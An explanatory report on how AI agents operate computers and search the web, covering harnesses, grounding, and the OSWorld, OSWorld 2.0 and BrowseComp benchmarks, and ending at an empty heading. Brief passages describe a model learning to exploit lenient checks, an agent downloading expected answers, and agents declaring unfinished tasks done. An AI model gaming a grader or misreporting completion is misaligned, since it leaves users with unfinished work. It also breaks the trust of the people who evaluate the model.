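# How well AI models use computers: web search, tool use and the operation of general software

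## What does it mean for an AI model to use a computer?

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, load a web page or press a button. To use a computer, it needs a second program, called a harness, which shows the model what is on the machine, for example through screenshots, and turns parts of the model's output into actions there. The harness also supplies the model's tools and limits how many steps it may take.

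An AI model that uses a computer is an agent. It repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result until it decides the task is finished. The actions may be web searches, pieces of code or mouse clicks. In the strict sense, computer use means only operating software made for people, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Such software has a graphical interface made up of windows, buttons, menus and images.

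A model can do nothing without a harness, so every test measures the two together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines what is being tested this way in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The same model can therefore score differently in different harnesses.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for developers, describes a loop of four steps.

1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction, for example to save a picture of a cat to the desktop, along with a list of the available tools.
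2. The model reasons about the request and replies with one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to a function, such as a search, a piece of code or a click. A click amounts to a name and a position, `left_click [512, 742]`, where the numbers count pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot.
3. The harness carries out the calls in order and returns the results, either as a new screenshot or as a short text such as "OK".
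4. The model reads the results. If work remains, it sends more tool calls and the cycle goes back to step 3. If not, it replies in ordinary text, and the harness treats a reply without tool calls as the end.

The loop ends when the model judges the task finished, even if it isn't. The harness also limits the number of rounds, since an agent that gets stuck could otherwise keep clicking indefinitely at the user's expense. Anthropic's sample program stops after ten rounds, and one of OpenAI's stops after twenty.

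A model can send several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. This saves time, but the typed text goes wherever the click put the cursor. Anthropic therefore tells developers to stop the batch at the first failure and report the remaining actions as not executed. The model then plans its next actions based on what happened.

The model keeps no memory between replies, so in Anthropic's loop the harness resends the whole conversation each time, including old screenshots. Each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units of text or image that models process and companies bill for. On a long job, the harness has to shrink or discard some of this history.

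*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the machine is in a state s(t), which includes every file, setting and open window. The model receives an observation o(t) and chooses an action a(t). The machine then moves to a new state, s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)), where T represents the software's response, and the model receives a new observation. The process is partially observable because an observation reveals only part of the state. A screenshot shows the visible windows at their current scroll position, but not the rest of a long document or whether the file on disk matches the one on the screen. The model has to guess these things or use an action to check them. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and judge the result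 after every step.

### Text, code and clicks

An agent that only needs information can often get it as text. It sends a query to a search tool and receives a list of results, or sends a web address to a page-reading tool and receives the page's text. The agent doesn't have to find buttons, and nothing changes on any machine. OpenAI recommends web search for public information that needs no interaction, and Anthropic gives similar advice.

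An agent can make changes by writing code or by calling an API, an interface that lets one program send commands to another without using the screen. For example, it might create a three o'clock meeting through a calendar's API, or write a short script that opens a file, edits it and saves it. This is fast and precise, but it works only if the program has an API or the file is in a format that code can read.

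An agent that chooses clicks and keystrokes from screenshots can, in principle, operate anything a person can, including old company software that has no API. Claude's desktop toolset has seventeen actions for this, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and zooming in on small text. However, the agent must find each control in the screenshot and look again to learn what its action did.

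In practice, the categories mix. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that move the mouse and press the keys, so that one tool call can contain a loop of actions. This still counts as computer use, because the script works through the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness that offers both screen actions and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Scores from such a harness measure something different from scores based on clicks alone.

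### Page source, accessibility tree and screenshot

Web pages also have an accessibility tree, a format between plain text and a picture. It is a text description of the elements on the screen, made for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind people. The browser turns the page's source code, which marks up elements such as headings, links and buttons, into an internal model called the DOM, then builds the tree from the DOM. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties for each element: its name, a longer description, its role (such as button or list) and its state (such as checked or unchecked).

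A harness can pass this tree to a model. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a line of the tree looks like `button "Search" [ref_4]`. To click the button, the model sends a click request with `ref_4` and the harness looks up the element, so the model doesn't need to locate the button on the screen. The reference still works after a layout shift that would make a pixel position wrong. It stops working when the page changes substantially, and the agent must then read the page again.

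Some web applications draw their contents on a canvas, an area of the page that the browser treats as one picture, and the accessibility tree often has no useful entry for anything inside it. Remote desktops and embedded video have the same problem. Desktop programs have accessibility trees too, but these can be very large. Xie and colleagues found that the raw version ran to millions of tokens, so they kept only each element's type, name, text, position and size before giving it to a model.

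Whether text or screenshots use fewer tokens depends on the page and on how much of it the harness sends. Anthropic's manual says that reading the tree of a typical page often takes fewer tokens than a screenshot, while its evaluation guide says that extracting the full DOM uses more. The two statements are consistent because the tree is a filtered version of the DOM. The guide favours text for summarising a Wikipedia article and screenshots for finding a laptop case on Amazon, because the DOM there is so large.

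An agent that has only the screenshot must find the exact place on the screen that an intended action refers to, a task researchers call grounding. *GoClick* (2026) writes this as a function, c = g(I, L), where I is the screenshot, L is a description such as "the blue submit button", and c is the position of the element's centre or of the box around it. Grounding is harder in interfaces than in ordinary photographs because screens have high resolution and the targets are small and often look alike.

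Many models write screen coordinates as text, digit by digit, which adds to the difficulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* that such a model has to infer how patches of an image correspond to pixel numbers, and that its accuracy drops on screen sizes it did not see in training. The website for XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* benchmark describes frameworks in which one model plans and another, trained for the purpose, finds the coordinates.

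### One cell, two routes

A small task shows the difference between code and clicks. It is adapted from an illustration in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), an account of a test by a benchmarking firm. A file called Supplies.xlsx holds this sheet:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Item | May | June |
| **2** | Paper | 120 | 130 |
| **3** | Ink | 48 | 52 |
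| **4** | Tape | 16 | 18 |
| **5** | Total | 184 | |

The agent must enter the June total in cell C5 and save the file. With code, it can use openpyxl, a free Python library for Excel files:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

wb = load_workbook("Supplies.xlsx")
ws = wb.active
ws["C5"] = ws["C2"].value + ws["C3"].value + ws["C4"].value
wb.save("Supplies.xlsx")
```

The script opens the workbook, picks a sheet, adds 130, 52 and 18, puts 200 in C5 and saves. It cannot misread a digit, but it can still go wrong because of things it doesn't check, and openpyxl's *Tutorial* warns of several. The `active` sheet is the first one unless something has changed that setting, and the June figures might be on another. Saving overwrites the old file without warning, and any drawn shapes in it are lost because the library does not read them. If C3 held a formula instead of a number, the library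 would by default return the formula's text, and the addition would fail. The agent can ask for stored values instead, but these date from the last time Excel read the sheet. Similarly, if the agent wrote the formula `=SUM(C2:C4)` into C5, the cell would have no stored result to check until a spreadsheet program opened the file and calculated the sum.

On the screen route, the agent starts by taking a screenshot. It reads the three June figures, adds them up and locates C5 in the image. In Artificial Analysis' illustration, it clicks at (210, 237), types 200 and presses Enter. A careful agent then takes another screenshot to check that 200 is in the right cell and that "Saved" appears beside the file name before it declares the task finished. The accessibility tree would help little here because Excel for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas.

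This route preserves the shapes and formulas, because Excel itself does the editing. But if the model reads 52 as 62, it will enter 210 even if every click is correct. A dialog box may also open and receive the keystrokes meant for the spreadsheet, or the agent may stop before the file has finished saving.

The click can also miss because of an error in the harness. Suppose the display measures 1512 by 982 pixels. Under the image limits in Anthropic's sample code, the harness must shrink the screenshot to 88% of the display's width and height, so it has to divide the model's coordinates by 0.88 before it clicks. The point (210, 237) in the screenshot is about (239, 269) on the real screen. A harness that skips the division clicks 32 pixels too high. If the spreadsheet rows are about 20 pixels tall, the total replaces one of the June figures.

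### How a benchmark scores such work

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For computer use, each task needs a machine that starts out the same every time. OSWorld (Xie et al.), a widely used example, runs its tasks in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and resets it from a snapshot. A setup script then downloads the files and opens the programs. The agent receives an instruction in plain language and works until it declares the task done or impossible, or reaches a maximum number of steps. "Impossible" is the right answer for 30 of the 369 tasks, for instance because they ask for a feature that does not exist.

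A script then checks the files and settings left at the end, whatever route the agent took. This is called final-state grading. In an example from Anthropic's evaluation guide, an agent announces that it has booked a flight, and the grader checks the database for a reservation. For the spreadsheet, Artificial Analysis' grader checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged, so an agent that uses a script gets the same score as one that clicks. The trajectory, the full record of the agent's observations and actions, doesn't affect the score, but researchers read it afterwards to find out what went wrong.

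The quality of the score depends on the checks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on a successor benchmark with longer tasks, describes checks that are too loose and checks that are too strict. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the script checks only the waypoints, a driving route passes. An overly strict check can reject a correct answer over a harmless difference in formatting. The original OSWorld's scripts may also save a file before inspecting it, so an agent that forgot to save could still pass.

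On a short task a plain pass or fail is enough. A long one may have dozens of checks, and a single verdict would then give the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed only the last detail. Researchers therefore report two numbers. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas. If task i earns a score s(i) between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

- partial score = 100 × (s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)) / N
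- binary completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s(i) = 1) / N

Partial score is the average share of checks passed per task, so unfinished work counts toward it. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes. For example, four tasks with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give a partial score of 70% and a binary completion of 25%.

The gap between partial score and binary completion widens as tasks involve more checks. *OSWorld 2.0* averages about 27 checks per task. An agent that passed each of 27 checks 97% of the time, independently, would have a partial score of 97% but complete only 44% of its tasks. For a user who wants a finished expense claim, binary completion is usually the more relevant measure. Partial score shows progress better, but it can overstate what an agent has done. In the spreadsheet task, with the two checks weighted equally, an agent that never touched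 the file would score 50%, because it would pass the check that the other cells are unchanged.

Two results reported under the same benchmark name may also cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* reports on 82 tasks from the August 2026 release of OSWorld 2.0, including one scored as zero because its setup failed, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* defines its scores over all 108 tasks of the June release.

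Researchers have people attempt the same tasks so that they can compare the models' scores with human performance. Xie and colleagues used computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. The students got about 72% of the tasks right. Practised users of the same programs would presumably do better, so a baseline like this is not an upper limit on human performance.

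Task difficulty can also be measured by how long people take. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR, an independent evaluator, cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is not how long an agent can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours, or it may fail the task.

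Developers can also use a benchmark's resettable machine and final-state check to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the behaviour that earned reward. The model makes its attempts on the machine and the check determines the reward, so a model can learn to exploit a check that passes incomplete or incorrect work.

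## How well do models operate desktop software, and can the scores be trusted?

On desktop tasks that take a person a few minutes, the best AI models now succeed more often than the students who first attempted the same tasks. On jobs that take a person an hour or two, the best model with results published by early September 2026 finishes about four in ten. These results come from the benchmarks OSWorld and its successor, OSWorld 2.0, both from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. Changing any one of the benchmark version, harness, step limit or scoring rule can shift a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

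### Short tasks on an Ubuntu desktop

OSWorld, a benchmark from April 2024, tests agents on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the GIMP image editor and the Thunderbird mail program. Eight of the 369 tasks need Google Drive, and network problems can spoil their setup, so Xie and colleagues let testers drop them and report a score over the other 361.

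Most tasks are short. The median task can be done in six actions (clicks, keystrokes or text entries), according to a count by Abhyankar and colleagues that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used in its review of the whole benchmark. In one six-action task, an image is open in GIMP and the agent must fill the background layer with green without changing the object layer. About 12% of the tasks require more than 20 actions. One of the longest, at 104 actions, is to mark multiple-choice exam papers against an answer key and record the scores in a spreadsheet.

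The students who set the human baseline got 72% of the tasks right, with a median time of about two minutes per task. The best model at the time got 12.24% right. Xie and colleagues found that models mostly failed because they were poor at locating things on the screen and had too little knowledge of how the programs worked.

### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

The OSWorld team spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release, but over the next fifteen months users including Anthropic, OpenAI and ByteDance reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains what caused these problems.

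Some problems came from changes to live websites. Sites redesigned their pages, blocked automated visitors or began to show CAPTCHAs. One task depended on an export feature that speedtest.net later removed. Other problems came from timing. In one task, the agent must copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document, and a setup script first presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If LibreOffice had not finished loading, the keystrokes missed the document and the task was set up incorrectly before the agent started.

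The graders also rejected correct work. Someone who asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs may or may not want it on the blank line between them, so a fair grader has to accept either result. Some tasks that the designers had marked as impossible were possible. For example, an agent could change the background of the code editor VS Code by installing an extension.

About ten people spent two months on repairs. They mostly rewrote the graders rather than the instructions, to keep the new scores as comparable as possible to the old ones. The new graders accept several correct answers to a task, tolerate small differences in colour or formatting, and often check a page's address instead of its internal structure. The setup scripts now wait for programs to load. The team also replaced websites that blocked bots too aggressively with similar ones.

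XLANG Lab also changed who runs the test. Developers had been running OSWorld on their own machines, where hardware speed could affect results, and some had modified tasks in ways that raised their scores. For the new verified leaderboard, developers submit their agent's code and the lab runs it on Amazon's cloud. Institutions the lab trusts may submit their monitoring data and trajectories instead.

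The lab released the repaired benchmark in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified, but Epoch AI points out that many people still call it OSWorld. An undated score labeled "OSWorld" could therefore come from either version.

### The verified board in August 2026

The official board separates three kinds of system. A general model has broad abilities, including computer use. A specialised model has been trained specifically for computer use. An agentic framework organises one or more models into a workflow.

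The standings below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results dated 7 August 2026. Yutori is a company with its own computer-use model. All the systems had a limit of 100 steps.

| System | Kind | Success rate | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | General model | 86.0% | 1 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | General model | 83.4% | 1 August 2026 |
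| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | General model | 80.7% | 9 July 2026 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B (H Company) | Specialised model | 80.4% | 20 April 2026 |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Framework | 90.2% | 25 July 2026 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Framework | 83.6% | 21 May 2026 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Framework | 81.5% | 21 May 2026 |

Fable 5's 86.0% and the Intelligence-Indeed framework's 90.2% measure different things, because Fable 5 worked through the screen alone, while all three frameworks in the table could also act by running code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own in March and 81.5% inside the Pointer framework in May, which suggests how much a framework can add. So a four-point lead for a framework over a bare model is weak evidence that the model inside it is better at using a computer.

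Differences of two or three points mean little. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 amounts to about nine tasks out of 361, and each model had only one run. An agent's score varies from run to run. The standard deviation was 1.5 points over ten runs of the Agent S3 framework with GPT-5, and 2.2 points over two runs of Holo3.

Developers also publish results from their own tests. R&D World (2026) collected several in June: 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. Of these, only Fable 5 had a verified entry by August, with a score one point higher than Anthropic's own figure.

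The top scores are well above the students' 72%, but the students attempted the tasks before the repairs, so errors in the benchmark may have caused some of their failures.

### Errors in the tasks and the graders

An agent that passes 86% of the tasks may have failed some of the other 14% because of errors in the test. Epoch AI checked for such errors when the best systems were scoring almost 70%. One author inspected every task and another checked a random sample. They judged that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid, a rate they consider ordinary for AI benchmarks.

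The errors can lower or raise a score. In one task the reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch calculated 25.27, so an agent that does the sum correctly fails. Another task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the grader requires pickup and return at noon, which the user never mentioned. A third task is to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", but the grader passes any reduction, so an agent can pass by zooming out to an unreadable 10%.

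A larger group of tasks is ambiguous but not broken. One instruction asks the agent to align the first textbox on a slide to the right. That could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes are grouped, so it isn't obvious which one is "the first". One Epoch author thought the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning. Guessing well is useful in an assistant, but it is a different skill from operating software, so a model that operates the programs well but guesses poorly will score below its real ability with them.

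Epoch also found that comparisons over time are unreliable. About 10% of the tasks use live data from the internet and can become harder or impossible when a website changes. XLANG Lab had edited about 10% of the instructions since the big repair of July 2025. Such corrections make the benchmark fairer, but they can also raise an agent's score when the agent hasn't improved. Because the test files are public, an agent with internet access could in principle download the expected result, although Epoch knew of no case of this.

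If a tenth of the tasks were still invalid, scores should level off around 90%, though lenient graders and later repairs could raise that limit. One framework already scores 90.2%, so OSWorld-Verified has little room left to distinguish the best systems.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had really failed in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet judged every run separately, and disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of them. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 runs and 30 of the others without seeing the models' answers.

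The audit found that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done what the user asked but the grader rejected it. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. OSWorld had ten in 57 (17.5%), eight from grader errors and two from broken tasks. One OSWorld task called for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. With so few runs, OSWorld's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%.

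For a model that scores 86%, an error rate of 17.5% among its failures would affect the score by only about two and a half points. But the rate is probably higher for the strongest models, because an agent that solves nearly all the sound tasks will fail mostly on the flawed ones. The audit also cannot establish whether scores are too low overall, because Dong and colleagues examined only failures and would have missed every case where a grader passes poor work, like the spreadsheet at 10% zoom.

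Even when its verdict is right, final-state grading does not show where a run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges, checked against human annotations, to decide which subgoals an agent had met. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% when graded this way, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. An agent can reach a correct result while skipping some of the expected subgoals, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that OSWorld marked failed runs as successes.

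### A reimbursement claim in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. The median of its 108 workflows takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. The programs include those from the original, along with video, music and scientific software. *OSWorld 2.0* gives an expense claim as an example of a workflow.

The agent has to submit a claim in ExpenseFlow, a mock company portal with an old-fashioned interface. It must find the right account codes and the rules for uploading documents in the company's guidelines, which are open on the screen. The receipts and electronic tickets are in an email account, and the matching charges are on a bank's website. The form also requires personal details that appear only in an earlier expense report.

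While the agent is working, a new email arrives and changes what the claim should contain. An agent that read the inbox only once, at the start, will submit the wrong claim. Some of the evidence also conflicts, and nothing on the machine shows which version is right, so the agent should ask the user. It then has to review and submit the form.

The benchmark includes 31 self-hosted websites, among them copies of email, banking and team-chat services. Their layouts do not change, they show no CAPTCHAs, and the grader can inspect their data after a run. The harness can deliver emails and chat messages while the agent works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers questions using only the facts supplied for that task. Only ten of the 108 tasks change during a run, and only six require the agent to consult the user.

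The designers also tried to avoid the grading problems of the first OSWorld. For each task, a coding agent writes tests of the grading script, two people independently complete the whole task, and several leading models attempt it. The team then looks for correct solutions that the grader rejected and for shortcuts that earned credit without completing the work. Scripts do most of the grading, but an AI judge decides matters such as whether an email suits its context. The judge's decisions account for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

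In the first results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, fully completing 20.6% of the 108 tasks (about 22). Its partial score was 54.8%, meaning it passed more than half of a task's checks on average. The same model scores about 83% on OSWorld-Verified. According to the paper, the agents could operate the software but lost track of requirements and failed to verify their work.

Partial scores can also hide differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. Epoch AI charts binary completion for the benchmark, while Steel.dev, which also tracks results, ranks systems by partial score because the low completion rates separate them poorly.

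### Step limits and harnesses

Changing the step limit can affect a score as much as switching to a new model. The table gives success rates on OSWorld-Verified at limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps, and partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 at 150, 300 and 500. The partial scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

| System | Benchmark | Lowest limit | Middle limit | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
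| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | OSWorld-Verified | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | OSWorld-Verified | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OSWorld 2.0, partial | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OSWorld 2.0, partial | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |

With a budget of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 appears more than twice as good as Opus 4.7, but at 500 steps the two are level. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* explains that the longest budget resembles realistic work and the shortest shows how efficient a model is. But the amount of work in a step varies between harnesses. GPT-5.5 sent several actions per step in these tests, while this run of Opus 4.7 sent one at a time. When *OSWorld 2.0* let Opus 4.8 batch its actions, the model averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps, or almost five per step.

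Batching actions can alone change how many tasks an agent finishes. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks with single actions and 18.2% with batches, although its partial score hardly changed. Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% with single actions and 20.6% with batches. These gaps are about five tasks and two tasks, so they may be partly due to chance.

Frameworks have a larger effect. o3 scored 23.0% on its own and 56.0% inside the Agent S2.5 framework, both with a limit of 100 steps. XLANG Lab takes this as evidence that a good framework can greatly improve the performance of a model not specifically trained for computer use.

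Some frameworks also make several attempts at each task and then select one. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with a single attempt and reached 69.9% with ten. Repeated attempts are harmless on a virtual machine that resets between them, but an agent on a real computer cannot start afresh after sending an email or submitting a claim. The single-attempt score therefore better indicates what a user would get.

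### Why 72.6% cannot be set beside 20.6%

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, not the 20.6% from June, which counts only fully completed tasks.

Even those two figures come from different tests. Opus 4.8 attempted all 108 tasks in the 24 June release. OpenAI used only the offline set from the 8 August release, a subset of tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI's announcement gives no binary completion score for GPT-6 Astra.

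The newest binary results come from Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every check on 41.7% of the tasks, Opus 5 on 39.6% and Fable 5 on 36.1%, averaged over five runs with a limit of 500 steps. Anthropic used the benchmark's August release and added later fixes, some from the benchmark's creators and some that Anthropic had reported to them.

| Model | Partial score | Binary completion | Tasks | Run by |
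|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release | Benchmark authors |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | August release, offline set | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | not given | August release, offline set | Benchmark authors |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | August release with fixes | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release with fixes | Anthropic |

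Both companies acknowledged that the tasks differed. For Opus 5, OpenAI used the benchmark authors' score and noted that it came from the official settings, not from Anthropic's "modified tasks and modified grading". Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* leaves out competitors' scores because, it says, the task files differ from those behind earlier results. A broken task should not count against a model, but if a developer helps to repair a test shortly before reporting a score on it, outsiders need to see its rivals' scores on the repaired version too.

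Opus 5 was tested under both sets of conditions, so it can be used to compare the two newer models roughly. Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 5 in Anthropic's test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 points higher than Opus 5 in OpenAI's. By this measure, the newer models were about equal in September, although Fable 5.1's raw score was more than five points higher.

The change in conditions also makes progress since June look faster than it was. Yutori lists earlier partial scores of 66.1% for Fable 5 and 70.6% for Opus 5. When Anthropic tested the same models on the repaired tasks, they scored 72.9% and 75.4%. These rises of about seven and five points must come from the tasks, the grading, other settings or chance. The same factors probably explain some of the rise in binary completion from 20.6% to 41.7%. Rerunning Opus 4.8 on the August tasks would show how much.

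Anthropic's safeguards, which block certain requests that could be dangerous, interrupted Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 on some tasks, and Anthropic scored those tasks as zero. The scores may therefore be slightly too low as a measure of how well the models operate the software. Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.8 as the AI judge, instead of the benchmark's original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the results, but the judge determines only a small part of the score.

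An official leaderboard where the benchmark's authors run every model on the same release would settle most of these questions. According to Yutori, the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard did not change between 25 June and 3 September, so its best binary result would still be Opus 4.8's 20.6%. However, OpenAI refers to an Opus 5 result on the official leaderboard for the August offline set, so Yutori's copy may be incomplete. Most of the newer scores come from the models' developers, and Steel.dev notes that reproductions by anyone other than the benchmark's authors are still rare.

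## Why did web search improve first?

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about half the questions in BrowseComp, a hard test of web search, but completed only 23% of the short desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified. The gap was even larger relative to human performance. People who tried BrowseComp solved only about 29% of its questions, fewer than o3, whereas students completed 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld.

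A web search agent works mostly with text, developers can check a short answer automatically, and a failed query does no harm. These advantages shrink when the user wants a long report with citations, and most disappear when the agent has to change something on a website.

### How a search agent works

A search agent alternates between sending queries and reading the pages it finds. The short snippets in the search results help it decide which pages to open. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write its trajectory as

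H = {q, (r(0), a(0), o(0)), (r(1), a(1), o(1)), …, (r(T), a(T))}

where q is the question, r(t) is a piece of reasoning, and a(t) and o(t) are the action and the observation, as before. The last action is the answer. Because the model sees this history at every step, a name from step 3 can become the query in step 40.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent which botanist, born in a port in the 1850s, served as a ship's doctor and named a fern after a sister. The agent splits the question into separate conditions and starts with the one that rules out the most people. Here that is the fern, because many ships carried doctors but few botanists named a fern after a sister. The agent searches with several wordings, opens the promising results, and notes each candidate along with the conditions that person meets. A page about the fern may mention a biography, and the biography may give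 a birthplace. If the birthplace is inland, the agent drops the candidate and goes back to its notes. Once a candidate meets every condition, the agent gives the name and cites the supporting pages.

Searching the web can take a lot of reading. *DR Tulu 2* notes that a single attempt during training often requires hundreds of searches. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp in July 2026, it allowed the model up to 10 million tokens per question, and the harness condensed the conversation whenever it reached 200,000 tokens.

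### From WebGPT to deep research

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early agent of this kind, was a version of the language model GPT-3 that used a text-only browser to send queries, follow links and save quotations for its answer. OpenAI trained it on human demonstrations and human judgements of which answers were better. The ReAct method, which Yao and colleagues presented in 2023, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, as in the trajectory above.

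Google launched Gemini Deep Research in late 2024, and OpenAI launched its own deep research agent in February 2025. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), both agents repeatedly write queries, read the results and look for gaps in what they have found. They then write a report of several pages with citations. Chen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with speeding up this development.

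### BrowseComp

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on another search benchmark, BrowseComp's writers started with a fact as the answer and added conditions until, as far as they could tell, only that fact fitted. They made sure that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that leading models of the time failed to find it. If another person could answer within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder.

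A writer who works backwards from the intended answer knows that it meets all the conditions but cannot be certain that nothing else does, so the highest fair score may be below 100%.

People attempting the questions could give up after two hours, and did on about 71% of them. GPT-4o, a general model, scored 0.6% without web access and 1.9% with it, so web access alone was not enough. OpenAI had trained its deep research agent to browse, and that agent scored 51.5%.

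Scores have risen steadily since then. The table gives the share of correct answers for single agents. The 2025 figures come from Wizwand's score tracker *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, the June figures from R&D World, and the September figures from OpenAI.

| System | BrowseComp score | Date of listing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | November 2025 |
| OpenAI deep research | 51.5% | November 2025 |
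| ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | September 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by about nine questions, too few to say which model searches better. Developers still report the test for new models. LLM Reference, another tracker, lists a score of 86.6% for DeepReinforce's Ornith-1.5-397B in November 2026.

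The search service also matters. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, compared four search providers and limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. The best combination, Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and 25 turns, scored 89.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%), which is consistent with the 90.8% in OpenAI's table.

### The tests that followed

BrowseComp runs on the live web, where pages and search rankings change, so two teams testing the same model may not get the same results. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. According to *CAFE* (2026), the collection mixes documents that people have confirmed support the answers with "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. It has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, according to *CORE* (2026). *CORE* also uses the 232 questions of BrowseComp-Wikipedia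 with a collection of about six million Wikipedia articles. With a fixed collection, researchers can tell whether a better score comes from the agent or from the search engine, but they learn less about how the agent copes with blocked or badly made pages.

Other tests require more than one fact. DeepSearchQA has 900 prompts in 17 fields and requires complete lists, so an agent loses credit for every item it misses. Scores on that test are also close to the maximum, with Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* listing 94.2% for Mythos 5. DRACO, from the search company Perplexity, has 100 research tasks based on real users' requests. Experts wrote the grading criteria, which cover factual accuracy, depth, presentation and citations.

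In July, Anthropic reported Opus 5's scores on BrowseComp, DeepSearchQA and DRACO. In September, its search section for Fable 5.1 included only DRACO and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but tests on which every leading model scores above 90% are of little use for evaluating a new model.

### What made search easier to train

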